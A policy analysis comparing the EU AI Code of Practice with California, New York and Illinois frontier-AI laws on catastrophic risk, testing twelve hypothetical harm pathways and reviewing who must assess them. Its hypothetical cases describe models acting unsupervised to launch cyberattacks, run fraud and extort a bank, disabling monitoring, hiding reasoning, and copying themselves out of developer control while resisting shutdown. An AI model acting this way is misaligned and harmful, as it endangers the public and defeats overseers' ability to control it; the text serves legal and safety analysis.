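Separating malfunctions from evasion suggests that a model that merely misunderstands its goal has not evaded anyone's control. But two of the committee's four examples barely concern control by the developer or user. The puzzle protected somebody else's website, and the chess models were pursuing the goal that researchers had set. Either the committee understood evasion more broadly than the bill's wording, or it did not choose the examples with that wording in mind.

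The most defensible reading is probably that a model evades control when it actively defeats a control its developer or user is trying to exercise, for example by ignoring an order to stop, disabling monitoring or hiding what it has done. On that reading, jailbreaks and honest errors would usually not count. California's instruction to construe the act liberally somewhat supports a wider reading there.

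Even on this reading, the test may cover some harms whose immediate cause was a mistake, because the harm has to arise from an incident "involving" evasion, which is looser than "caused by". If an agent switched off its monitoring and then shut down a hospital's ventilators through an ordinary error, the same incident would involve both evasion and a mistake.

### The three exclusions

An exclusion removes only the risk that comes from the excluded source, so a pathway can survive in part.

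The first exclusion covers risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. It reflects the idea of "marginal risk", which the committee took from the governor's expert working group, that the law should deal with risks beyond those people already face from older technologies such as search engines. The exclusion applies when a model recites a published method for making a toxin. It doesn't cover further help in working out why each of the user's attempts failed, unless similar troubleshooting is also public.

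The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from arguing that its model's dangerous instructions added nothing because a rival's chatbot already gave them. Text that a chatbot wrote and someone then posted on a website is hard to classify, because the website is public but the original source is a foundation model.

The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation that uses a model. It doesn't cover state or foreign governments, and it doesn't mention private contractors, who would presumably argue that their work for an agency is federal activity. California's act also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. New York's act has no matching clause, but it exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state.

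The third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It is probably meant to reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

According to the committee's analysis, three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) asked for a statement that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The exclusion is narrower than that. If a customer retrained a frontier model and the altered model gave expert-level help with a weapon, the exclusion would not apply, because the model would have contributed materially.

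SB 53 also repeats the whole definition in the Labor Code, as part of its whistleblower protections. That copy uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", so it has no minimum of 10^26 operations. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger that the company has no duty to assess. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

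### Earlier versions of SB 53

Both states started with different definitions. The table sets the earlier ones beside the current text.

| | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | RAISE Act as first signed | Current text in both states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical risk | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
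| Damage | More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to property, not counting equity |
| Limit on events | None | Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct | None | Single incident |
| CBRN weapon | Creation and release | Expert-level help with creation or release | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release |
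| Cyberattack | Any | Model conducts it or assists | Only if it is a crime by an unsupervised model | Only by an unsupervised model |
| Other crimes by the model | Any that require at least gross negligence | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Any that require at least gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Human role in those crimes | "Limited" intervention | "Limited" intervention | No meaningful intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
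| Evading control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exclusions | None | None | None, but a rule on intervening human actors | Three |

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) still described it that way in April. The definition in the March text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), served only to settle which warnings an employee could safely give, which may be why it was so broad. It covered any cyberattack, regardless of who directed it, and almost any serious crime by a model. It was narrower than the later versions in one respect, because the developer's activity had to "result in" the harm, not just contribute to it.

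On 8 July the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rewrote SB 53 as a bill about safety protocols and transparency reports. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that he called the new text "a working draft". The text introduced the phrase "materially contribute" and a loose limit on events, and it listed four dangerous capabilities, including the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The same Assembly committee's analysis of 16 July, also titled *SB 53* (2025), defended the high severity threshold, arguing that the law should capture "only the most dire situations".

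Legislators amended the bill again on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, according to the bill history on FastDemocracy. The changes were large enough to send it back to the committee, whose chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it "substantially amended" at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The amendments between the two hearings widened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The other main changes narrowed it. The amendments removed "scheme, or course of conduct" and assistance with a cyberattack. They replaced "limited human intervention" with no meaningful oversight of any kind, and reduced the serious and violent felonies, which in California include arson and kidnapping, to murder and assault. They also added the exclusions and the equity rule.

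The lower threshold adds incidents with 51 to 100 victims, but dropping assisted cyberattacks removes a class of pathways no matter how many people die. Overall, the definition probably covers less than it did in July.

The September analysis gave a general reason for the narrowing, "to address opposition concerns". Its examples included the merging of dangerous capabilities into the main definition, the equity rule, and the exemptions for public information and federal activity. It gave no reason for lowering the casualty threshold. Another official analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, already gives the threshold as 50 and describes an incident-reporting system run by the Attorney General. The final text moved that system to the Office of Emergency Services, so the threshold fell before the last round of amendments.

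The committee's justification for the list also fits the final September text less well than the July text. In both analyses, the committee argued in almost the same words that each kind of conduct once required expert knowledge. Its example was that launching a large cyberattack used to take a skilled computer scientist, whereas a model can now write the malicious code. That is a reason to worry about unskilled people who get help from a model, and the July text covered them. The September text covers a cyberattack only when no person meaningfully supervises the model.

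### What New York replaced

The original RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined "critical harm", a term also used in California's vetoed SB 1047. A developer's use, storage or release of a model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm, and the harm had to come about in one of two ways. The first was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, whether or not the model gave expert-level help. The second was a model acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime under New York's penal law, if the crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

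Developers had to test whether a model might evade control in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, but evading control was not itself a route to that harm.

Under the original, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This rule resembles the tests courts use to decide who should pay for an injury. It suited a law that banned developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because under that ban the definition decided whether a release was legal.

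The 2026 replacement removed that rule and the broad crime clause, halved the casualty threshold, and added evasion of control, the single-incident limit, the three exclusions and the equity rule. Each version covers something that the other misses. The original would have covered the building agent that switched off the fire alarms, if at least 100 people had died and a human in its place would have been grossly negligent. The replacement covers a model that escapes its developer and causes mass casualties without doing anything that a court could match to a crime.

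The legislative findings in the replacement bill give no reason for dropping "critical harm". They describe the aim as more transparency and repeat many of California's findings. California's legislature wrote that catastrophic risks could come from both "malicious uses and malfunctions" and named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's version of that sentence leaves out those examples, so a lawyer arguing in court for a wide reading of the definition's conduct tests has less to cite in New York than in California.

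The most likely reason for the change is that New York wanted to match California. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the states' core obligations "appear to be intentionally harmonized".

### How far Illinois matches

Illinois lawmakers wanted a "de facto" national standard and acted at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins with California's wording, from "foreseeable and material risk" to the threshold of more than 50 people. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definition consistent with the other two, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls it "virtually identical", including the same three exclusions.

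Illinois may list fraud as a separate crime, which neither California nor New York does. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois crimes includes fraud, but this may be a paraphrase of "theft by false pretense", which already covers most frauds that take people's money. If fraud is listed separately, the Illinois statute would also cover deceptions that cause damage without the model taking anything, and a developer could not rely on its California assessment for those.

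## Testing the definitions on twelve harm pathways

Applying the EU Code and the state definition to the same concrete events shows which words include or exclude a harm. The result depends heavily on the choice of events. Someone who had just read SB 53 could make it look complete by picking a bioweapon, an autonomous cyberattack and a runaway AI agent, or nearly useless by picking harms that build up over years. To limit this bias, the tester should take the cases from a catalogue of risks compiled by somebody else and write down the facts of each case before reading the legal texts.

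### Where to find fair cases

Researchers already use catalogues in this way. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compared the risks that OpenAI's safety policy prioritises with the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted financial news by type of AI risk, using categories from the same database to reduce the researcher's discretion. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) linked 19 public tests of AI models to the Code's four risks through specific harms, because the legal categories are broad and each test measures something narrow.

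Three risk catalogues suit the purpose here. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks found in 86 academic documents into 13 categories, from loss of control to harms to animals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The MIT repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

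None of the catalogues is neutral. Uuk and colleagues adopted the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and drew some of their search terms from the Act's own examples, so their categories resemble the Code's wider list of examples. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. A set of cases drawn only from their report would therefore favour the Code's four specified risks. The catalogues also share some authors. Carina Prunkl worked on both the taxonomy and the international report, and Peter Slattery on both the taxonomy and the repository.

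A catalogue supplies types of risk, but someone must still choose the number of deaths, the number of incidents and who gave the orders. Those details determine most of the results. Several numbers in the twelve cases below, such as 80 deaths and $1.2 billion, are just above the state thresholds. This helps show how each condition works, but it makes the set unsuitable for estimating how much real harm each text covers. A single case outside a definition proves that a gap exists, but twelve cases cannot show how often such events happen or how a court or the AI Office would rule on them.

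### The facts

In every case, the developer has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter and counts as a large frontier developer under the state laws. The risk was foreseeable and material, the model contributed materially to the harm, and none of the three exclusions applies. These assumptions favour the state definition, because in practice a developer could dispute any of them.

1. A person with no laboratory training makes a pathogen with a model's help, including advice on why earlier attempts failed, and releases it. 500 people die.
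2. A chemicals company asks a model how to scale up a process for making a pesticide. The instructions are wrong, a vessel bursts, and the toxic cloud kills 80 people in the next town.
3. A criminal group uses a model to break into electricity companies and wipe their systems. Its members choose each target and approve each step. They have bought a version of the model meant for security firms, so they have no safeguards to defeat. The damage to equipment and data comes to $3 billion.
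4. A software company leaves a model running unattended to look for bugs. The model launches the same attack on the same electricity companies, though nobody asked it to, and nobody notices until the attack is over.
5. A man tells a model to earn money online and stops checking on it. Over six weeks, the model persuades 200,000 people to put $6,000 each into a fund that does not exist, and takes $1.2 billion.
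6. In the month before a national election, a contractor uses a model to hold private conversations with eight million voters through fake accounts. The model tells each voter whichever lie is most likely to change their vote. Nobody dies.
7. An electricity company lets a model balance supply and demand on its grid. In a heatwave the model misreads a sensor and cuts off a region for two days, and 120 people die. The operators could have overridden it at any time.
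8. A group uses a model to choose a target and plan an attack with small drones carrying ordinary explosives. Members of the group fly the drones. 80 people die.
9. Hundreds of investment firms trade through agents built on the same model. One morning the agents all sell at once, and shares lose $50 billion in value before the exchanges stop trading.
10. Over a year, 300 people in different places die by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot that agreed with their despair.
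11. A model copies itself to servers outside its developer's control and resists attempts to shut it down. It has harmed nobody so far.
12. Over ten years, the few companies and government offices that control the best models take over most decisions about credit, jobs and public spending. Each step is small and lawful.

Cases 1 to 7 and case 11 each fit a section of the international report. The chatbot case only loosely matches the report's section on human autonomy. The market crash and the concentration of power match Uuk and colleagues' categories "economy" and "power". The drone attack fits neither catalogue well, but the MIT repository has a category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

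### Weapons and accidents

The pathogen release falls under both texts. A model that lets an untrained person make a pathogen lowers the barriers for malicious actors, which the Code's CBRN entry expressly includes. Whether the state definition applies depends on the term "expert-level". The model explained why an attempt failed, as a specialist would, and this enabled a novice to succeed, so its help qualifies whether the term describes the quality of the help or its effect. If the model had given only an outline and the person had worked out the rest from textbooks, it would be unclear whether the help qualified. A developer could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

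The Code's CBRN entry includes accidents, so it covers the pesticide accident, as it did the chlorine leak in the previous section. The state test excludes both because it requires a "weapon". A signatory might object that "chemical" in the Code's entry means chemical weapons, but the entry also mentions "materials". The pesticide accident meets the state laws' severity threshold and single-incident condition, but neither law requires developers to assess it.

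The drone attack is also deliberate mass killing, but neither list covers it. Ordinary explosives are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the attack involves no hacking, manipulation or loss of control, so it falls under none of the Code's four risks. The state laws' weapon test is limited to the same four kinds of weapon, so it excludes the attack too. Their crime test includes murder, but only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here people flew the drones.

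The Code's open identification duty still applies to the drone attack, because public security is one of the five types of risk that a signatory has to consider. But the signatory could probably remove the risk at the filter. Weaker models and ordinary mapping software can also help plan a route and a time, so it is hard to argue that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Of the twelve cases, this one is the most likely to go unassessed under all three documents.

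### Cyberattacks, fraud and extortion

The two cyberattacks do identical damage, and both fall under the Code's specified risks. The group's attack is clearly cyber offence, since it is large-scale, sophisticated and aimed at critical infrastructure. The unattended model's attack is slightly harder to classify, because a model that attacks without being told to does not obviously "enable" anybody. But a company whose bug-finding tool attacks power companies has lost the ability to reliably direct it, so the signatory would have to examine the pathway as loss of control if it did not examine it as cyber offence.

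The state definition covers the unattended attack but not the one the group directed, because it requires "no meaningful human oversight". The two attacks are equally bad for the electricity companies and their customers, and the developer might use the same tests to find out whether its model could carry out either. A developer that tested for cyber capability to assess the unattended attack would therefore learn much of what it needed to know about the directed one, but the law doesn't require it to draw any conclusion about the directed attack.

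Unattended attacks have already happened. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. After such incidents, claiming that these attacks are not foreseeable is a weak reason for leaving this pathway out of an assessment.

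The investment fraud is arguable under both texts. In the state definition, "theft by false pretense" describes the conduct exactly, and the man who started the model had stopped supervising it. The remaining question is whether one continuing plan is a "single incident", which also arose in the previous section with the thefts from many bank accounts. If it is, the loss is $1.2 billion and the definition applies. If each victim is a separate incident, the largest loss is $6,000. Treating the plan as a single incident is easier to defend in California than in New York.

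The fraud fits the wording of the Code's entry on harmful manipulation, because the model deceived people on a large scale and adapted its approach to each of them. A signatory could reply that 200,000 victims are not a "large population" and that the entry concerns influence over public life, because it mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights. That reply is weaker, because the entry's wording is only that such capabilities "could" undermine those things. Even if the reply succeeded, the fraud would still fall under the open identification duty as a risk to economic security.

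Suppose instead that the unsupervised model worked in a bank's accounts department, found evidence of a crime in the files, and demanded $1.1 billion from the bank for its silence. If the bank paid, this would be extortion causing one loss in one incident, which the state definition fairly clearly covers. Coverage under the Code is less clear, because the case involves no hacking and a plain threat is not obviously persuasion or deception. The signatory might treat it as "personalised targeting" of high-stakes decision-makers, or as loss of control. But none of the four entries mentions extortion or theft, which state law names, so the Code covers these crimes only if one of its broader entries fits.

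### Escapes and errors

The escaped model falls under the Code's loss of control entry, which requires no damage. Under the state definition, the result depends on how the developer reads the word "risk". The definition concerns a risk that harm will follow, so the developer can consider what the model might do next. On that reading, the escape counts if mass casualties or a loss above $1 billion are a foreseeable and material possibility. If the developer considers only what the model has already done, the definition does not apply, because the model evaded control but caused no deaths or property damage.

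The second reading is better. Both state laws require a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They also treat some deception of the developer as a reportable incident when it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. These provisions would make little sense if the risk began only with the first casualties. Still, the developer has to connect the escape to a harm above the threshold, and it could conclude that its model is too weak to cause one. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's paper, describes catastrophic risks as "CBRN attacks, autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks, and loss of control". That summary leaves out the required link to a harm above the threshold, so a reader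 would assume that the escaped model meets the definition without it.

This step will come up often. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom's 18 November 2026 announcement of proposals for stricter rules referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

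The grid error kills 120 people but falls under neither the four specified risks nor the state definition. Nobody attacked the grid, and the operators could have overridden the model, so they had not lost control of it. The error does not count as "evading" under the state definition because the model only misread a sensor. Bengio and colleagues divide malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control. Both lists include loss of control, but neither includes reliability.

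The open identification duty applies, since the Code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. When applying the filter, a signatory could argue that a much weaker model might also have misread the sensor. But an electricity company would not let a weak model run its grid. The accident becomes possible only when models are good enough for companies to trust them with such work, and on that view the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. The compromise reading of "specific" would probably keep the risk in, while the narrow reading would let the signatory drop it.

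### Harms without a single event or a countable loss

The election campaign closely fits the Code's description of harmful manipulation. It falls outside the state definition because it causes no deaths or loss of property, however many voters the contractor deceives. It would still fall outside if the model ran the campaign unsupervised, because lying to voters is not one of the listed crimes.

The market crash causes large financial losses, but lost equity value does not count as property damage in either state. The crash would fall outside the definition even without that rule, because selling shares is neither a listed crime nor evasion of control. None of the Code's four entries fits either. However, economic security is among the examples for the open identification duty, and the signatory would find several of the Code's contributing characteristics, since the crash happens fast and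 one agent's sales trigger another's. The signatory could argue for dropping the crash from the identified risks because far simpler trading programs can also set off a chain of selling, or for keeping it because so many firms rely on one model only because it is better than the alternatives.

The chatbot deaths total six times the state casualty threshold, but they do not meet the "single incident" requirement or any of the three conduct tests. Under the Code, as with the public mental health example discussed earlier, they probably fall outside harmful manipulation, and the signatory could drop them at the filter.

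Concentration of power is one of the Code's listed examples, so a signatory has to consider it. The argument about weaker models applies less here than to the chatbot deaths, because the advantage comes from controlling better models than everyone else. The condition that the impact can spread through the value chain is harder to meet, since a company that kept its best model for its own use would have no customers to spread it. The pathway meets almost none of the state definition's conditions, because nobody dies, no property is destroyed, and ten years of small steps are not an incident.

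These slow cases are not unusual. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks from AI "tend to be cumulative rather than sudden events". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise describes the impacts of what it calls social cognition and structural risks as long-term and cumulative. If so, the state laws' single-incident condition excludes the usual form of societal harm. The condition is consistent with the legislatures' aim of regulating catastrophes, but it means that developers have no duty under these laws to watch for slower harms.

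### The results

California and New York share one column because their definitions match. Where the table gives two deciding words, the first comes from the Code and the second from the state definition.

| Case | EU Code | State definition | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pathogen release, 500 deaths | Specified: CBRN | Covered | "barriers to entry"; "expert-level" |
| 2. Pesticide accident, 80 deaths | Specified: CBRN | Not covered | "accidents"; "weapon" |
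| 3. Directed cyberattack, $3 billion | Specified: cyber offence | Not covered | "large-scale"; "no meaningful human oversight" |
| 4. Unattended cyberattack, $3 billion | Specified: cyber offence or loss of control | Covered | "reliably direct"; "no meaningful human oversight" |
| 5. Unattended fraud, $1.2 billion | Arguable: harmful manipulation, or open identification duty only | Arguable | "large populations"; "single incident" |
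| 6. Election manipulation, no deaths | Specified: harmful manipulation | Not covered | "large populations"; "death" and "property" |
| 7. Grid error, 120 deaths | Open identification duty only | Not covered | "losing the ability"; "evading" |
| 8. Drone attack, 80 deaths | Open identification duty only | Not covered | "chemical, biological, radiological" and "nuclear" in both |
| 9. Market crash, $50 billion of equity | Open identification duty only | Not covered | "economic security"; the equity rule |
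| 10. Chatbot-linked suicides, 300 deaths | Open identification duty only | Not covered | "strategic"; "single incident" |
| 11. Escaped model, no harm yet | Specified: loss of control | Arguable | "losing the ability"; "risk" |
| 12. Concentration of power | Open identification duty only | Not covered | "concentration of power"; "single incident" |

Six of the twelve cases clearly fall under the Code's four specified risks, and the fraud case arguably does too. The other five fall only under the open identification duty. The state definition clearly covers two cases, arguably covers two more, and leaves out eight.

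The two counts mean slightly different things. A signatory must carry the six specified cases through the whole assessment, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accurately calls the four specified risks "a mandatory floor". The signatory must also consider the remaining types of risk, but it might lawfully drop all of them at the filter. The Code therefore requires a full assessment of six to twelve cases, depending largely on how the signatory reads "specific to high-impact capabilities". For the state definition the range is two to four. The ranges do not overlap, even though the assumptions about foreseeability and material contribution favoured the states.

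All eight cases that the state definition leaves out fail the conduct tests, and four of them (the pesticide accident, the directed cyberattack, the grid error and the drone attack) fail only those tests. Lowering the severity threshold from 50 people to one would not bring in any of the eight, though it would make the escaped model easier to include. In this set, coverage depends far more on what the model does than on how much harm follows, so "severity-based" is a poor description of the state definition.

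The state laws add little to the list of cases that a developer subject to both regimes must assess. None of the twelve cases clearly falls under the state definition and outside the Code's four risks. The fraud does so only on the wide reading of "single incident" and the narrow reading of "large populations". The extortion variation would be more likely to fall under the state definition alone.

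### Changing the facts

Suppose first that 49 people die in each case that originally involved deaths. The state definition then no longer covers the pathogen release, and the unattended cyberattack is the only case it clearly covers. The number of cases covered falls from between two and four to between one and three. If deaths and injuries count together, two serious injuries in addition to the 49 deaths would bring the pathogen release back under the definition. The Code's count stays the same because none of its four entries has a threshold.

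The threshold matters less in practice than this change suggests. Developers assess their models before any harm occurs, and a model that can help someone kill 49 people with a pathogen can usually help them kill 500. The threshold matters more where the size of the harm is easier to predict, as with an explosion in a building of known capacity. The threshold is also not very high. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 types of risk on a five-level severity scale. On that scale, "catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths, and an event with 51 casualties is only "substantial".

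Splitting the harm among unrelated incidents has a larger effect. If ten strangers each release a pathogen that kills 50 people, the total is still 500, but no release kills more than 50. Four separate unattended cyberattacks costing $750 million each would also fall below the damage threshold. If the 200,000 fraud victims fall for unrelated schemes, the stronger argument for covering the fraud no longer applies. Only the escaped model remains arguable, so the state definition covers at most one case, and the Code's count does not change.

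If a person is in charge, the unattended cyberattack and the fraud are no longer covered, and the cyberattack becomes the same as the directed one. The pathogen release is still covered because the weapon test has no condition about oversight. This change cannot be applied to the escaped model, since a model with somebody in charge of it has not escaped. The range for the state laws becomes one to two.

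Conversely, if the groups in cases 3 and 8 gave one instruction and left the rest to the model, the cyberattack and the drone attack would both become arguable, and the state range would widen to between two and six. In the drone attack, the model would be choosing and killing the victims, which would be murder if a human did it. The Code's four risks would still not cover that attack, because the model would be doing what the group asked and the group could call it off, so nobody would have lost control.

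Together, these four changes raise the number of cases the state definition covers from zero to six and leave the Code's count unchanged. That comparison is unfair to the states, because every change concerns a condition that only their definition has. The Code's entries depend on other facts. If the directed cyberattack hit one small firm, it would no longer be large-scale. If the eight million voters received false information because the model was mistaken, the distortion would no longer be strategic. If the model's faulty advice made a building collapse instead of a pesticide vessel burst, the accident would not be a CBRN accident. With all three changes, the Code's specified risks cover three or four cases instead of six or seven. A case outside those risks still falls under the Code's open identification duty, and a signatory needs a reason to drop it, whereas nothing further requires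 anyone to look at a case outside the state definition.

### Changing the catalogue

The proportions also depend on the choice of catalogue. Keeping only the nine cases that match the international report removes the drone attack, the market crash and the concentration of power. The Code's specified risks then cover six or seven of the nine cases, instead of six or seven of twelve, and the state definition covers two to four.

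Using all of Uuk and colleagues' categories has the opposite effect. The twelve cases include nothing on discrimination, the environment or harms to non-humans. Adding one typical case for each, such as systematically biased hiring, would bring the set to 15 without raising either count, because the Code's four risks and the state conduct tests leave out all three. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds the same gap in the Code, with almost no reference to fundamental rights in the four risks apart from a limited one under harmful manipulation. The Code does, however, list all three subjects among its examples for the open identification duty.

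Weighting each case by its likelihood and severity would improve the test, and Saeri and colleagues offer the most recent numbers. Their experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. They estimated that, if current practice continues, 18 of the 24 types of risk each have a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The five types they rated most severe included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. The state definition covers parts of the first two and none of the third. The Code lists concentration of power only as an example.

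But these numbers cannot go straight into the table. As Saeri and colleagues stress, they summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. The categories are also broader than the distinctions in the legal texts. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers any harm in which a human uses AI as a weapon, so it includes the pathogen release, the directed cyberattack and the drone attack. Of these, the state definition covers only the pathogen release, while the Code's four risks also cover the cyberattack. Weighting the cases properly would require a separate estimate for each, including how often the attackers supervise the model and how often the harm comes in one incident. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel for these estimates.

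## Finding who must assess a covered pathway

A harm pathway can fall squarely within a legal definition and still have no assessor. The definition settles which harms the rules are about, and other provisions settle who, if anyone, must examine them. Four questions help to find those provisions:

1. Does the text require the developer to assess the risk, or only to describe how it approaches assessment?
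2. Which team inside the company does the work?
3. Must anyone outside the company look?
4. Which authority sees the result, and can it object?

A regulator with the power to test a model but no duty to do so is not an assessor, however good its testers are.

### Inside a company that has signed the Code

The Code requires signatories to assess every systemic risk they identify. This duty covers a particular pathway only if it appears in the scenarios they develop. Measure 3.3 then requires risk modelling, which the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter defines as a process for "specifying pathways".

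The signatory decides how many scenarios to write, as long as the set is "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating the risk. A signatory whose only cyber scenario is an attack on a bank would struggle to justify having none about electricity grids, because the cyber offence entry mentions critical infrastructure. Leaving out an attack on a car park's ticket machines would be easier to justify.

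Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviours as well as those in the scenarios. This can reveal a pathway that nobody had thought of. For instance, if biology testers noticed that a model was hiding its reasoning, the signatory would have to consider that the next time it listed possible risks, because Measure 2.1 covers relevant information about the model.

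Appendix 3.4 sets out who does the testing. Each team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A doctorate, a published test for that risk or three years' work in the field would each be evidence of this. The team must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough staff, computing power and time. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

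Measure 8.1 covers the responsibilities of executives and the board. A signatory can satisfy it by making executives such as the head of research responsible for the risks their work creates, and assigning a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, to monitor and conduct risk assessments. That separate executive must not also run research or product development. A board committee oversees all these executives, and an internal auditor reports to the board on whether the process is adequate.

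### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. Signatories can go without external evaluators in two cases.

One is to show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk. The signatory must not foresee any materially different scenario, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk), and there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The benchmarks include tests of general capability, so this will rarely help with a company's most advanced release, but it suits smaller and cheaper versions. A weakness is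 that the reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code's publication and never went through the Code's assessment, provided that the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a signatory searches and finds nobody qualified. The signatory has to start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception will probably matter most where few specialists exist, as with manipulation over long conversations.

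Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The signatory normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators choose what to study, so they may find a neglected pathway, but the Code doesn't require them to look for one.

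### What the AI Office sees and what it can do

A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report under Measures 7.1 to 7.7. Besides describing the model and how the company intends it to behave, the report must include:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, with the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- a description of how the signatory looked for risks beyond the four specified ones
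- the results of the risk modelling and of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- any available reports from external evaluators, or a justification for having used none
- a description of the safety and security measures and the limits of the safety measures
- any development that materially changes the risk landscape, such as a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder for people to read

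The second item lets the Office notice a risk that the signatory dropped at the filter. However, a signatory could describe its process in general terms without naming every risk it dropped, and the Office would then have to ask for more.

The Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. The signatory can submit it on the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office already has an interim report and considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. Any objection will usually come after release. The signatory must update the report when something materially undermines its justification, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

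Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance if the provider's answers are insufficient. It must consult the AI Board first. When investigating systemic risks, it can examine a pathway that the provider left out, even if the provider has answered every question.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and can make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. Under Article 93, it can also request compliance measures, safeguards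 or restrictions on the model's availability, according to its tender notice *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*.

These are strong powers, but under Article 92 the Office "may" evaluate, so it doesn't have to examine any given pathway. Its capacity is also limited. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to scan the frontier of AI development. They supported a safety unit of 100 people. The European Commission (2026) expects to offer about 40 contract posts in 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the Act, including posts for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists.

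Outside contractors cover part of the shortfall. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the tender at €9.08 million, split into six lots. Five of the lots cover one type of risk each: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. The sociotechnical lot goes beyond the four risks the Code specifies, so it may cover some harms that signatories drop.

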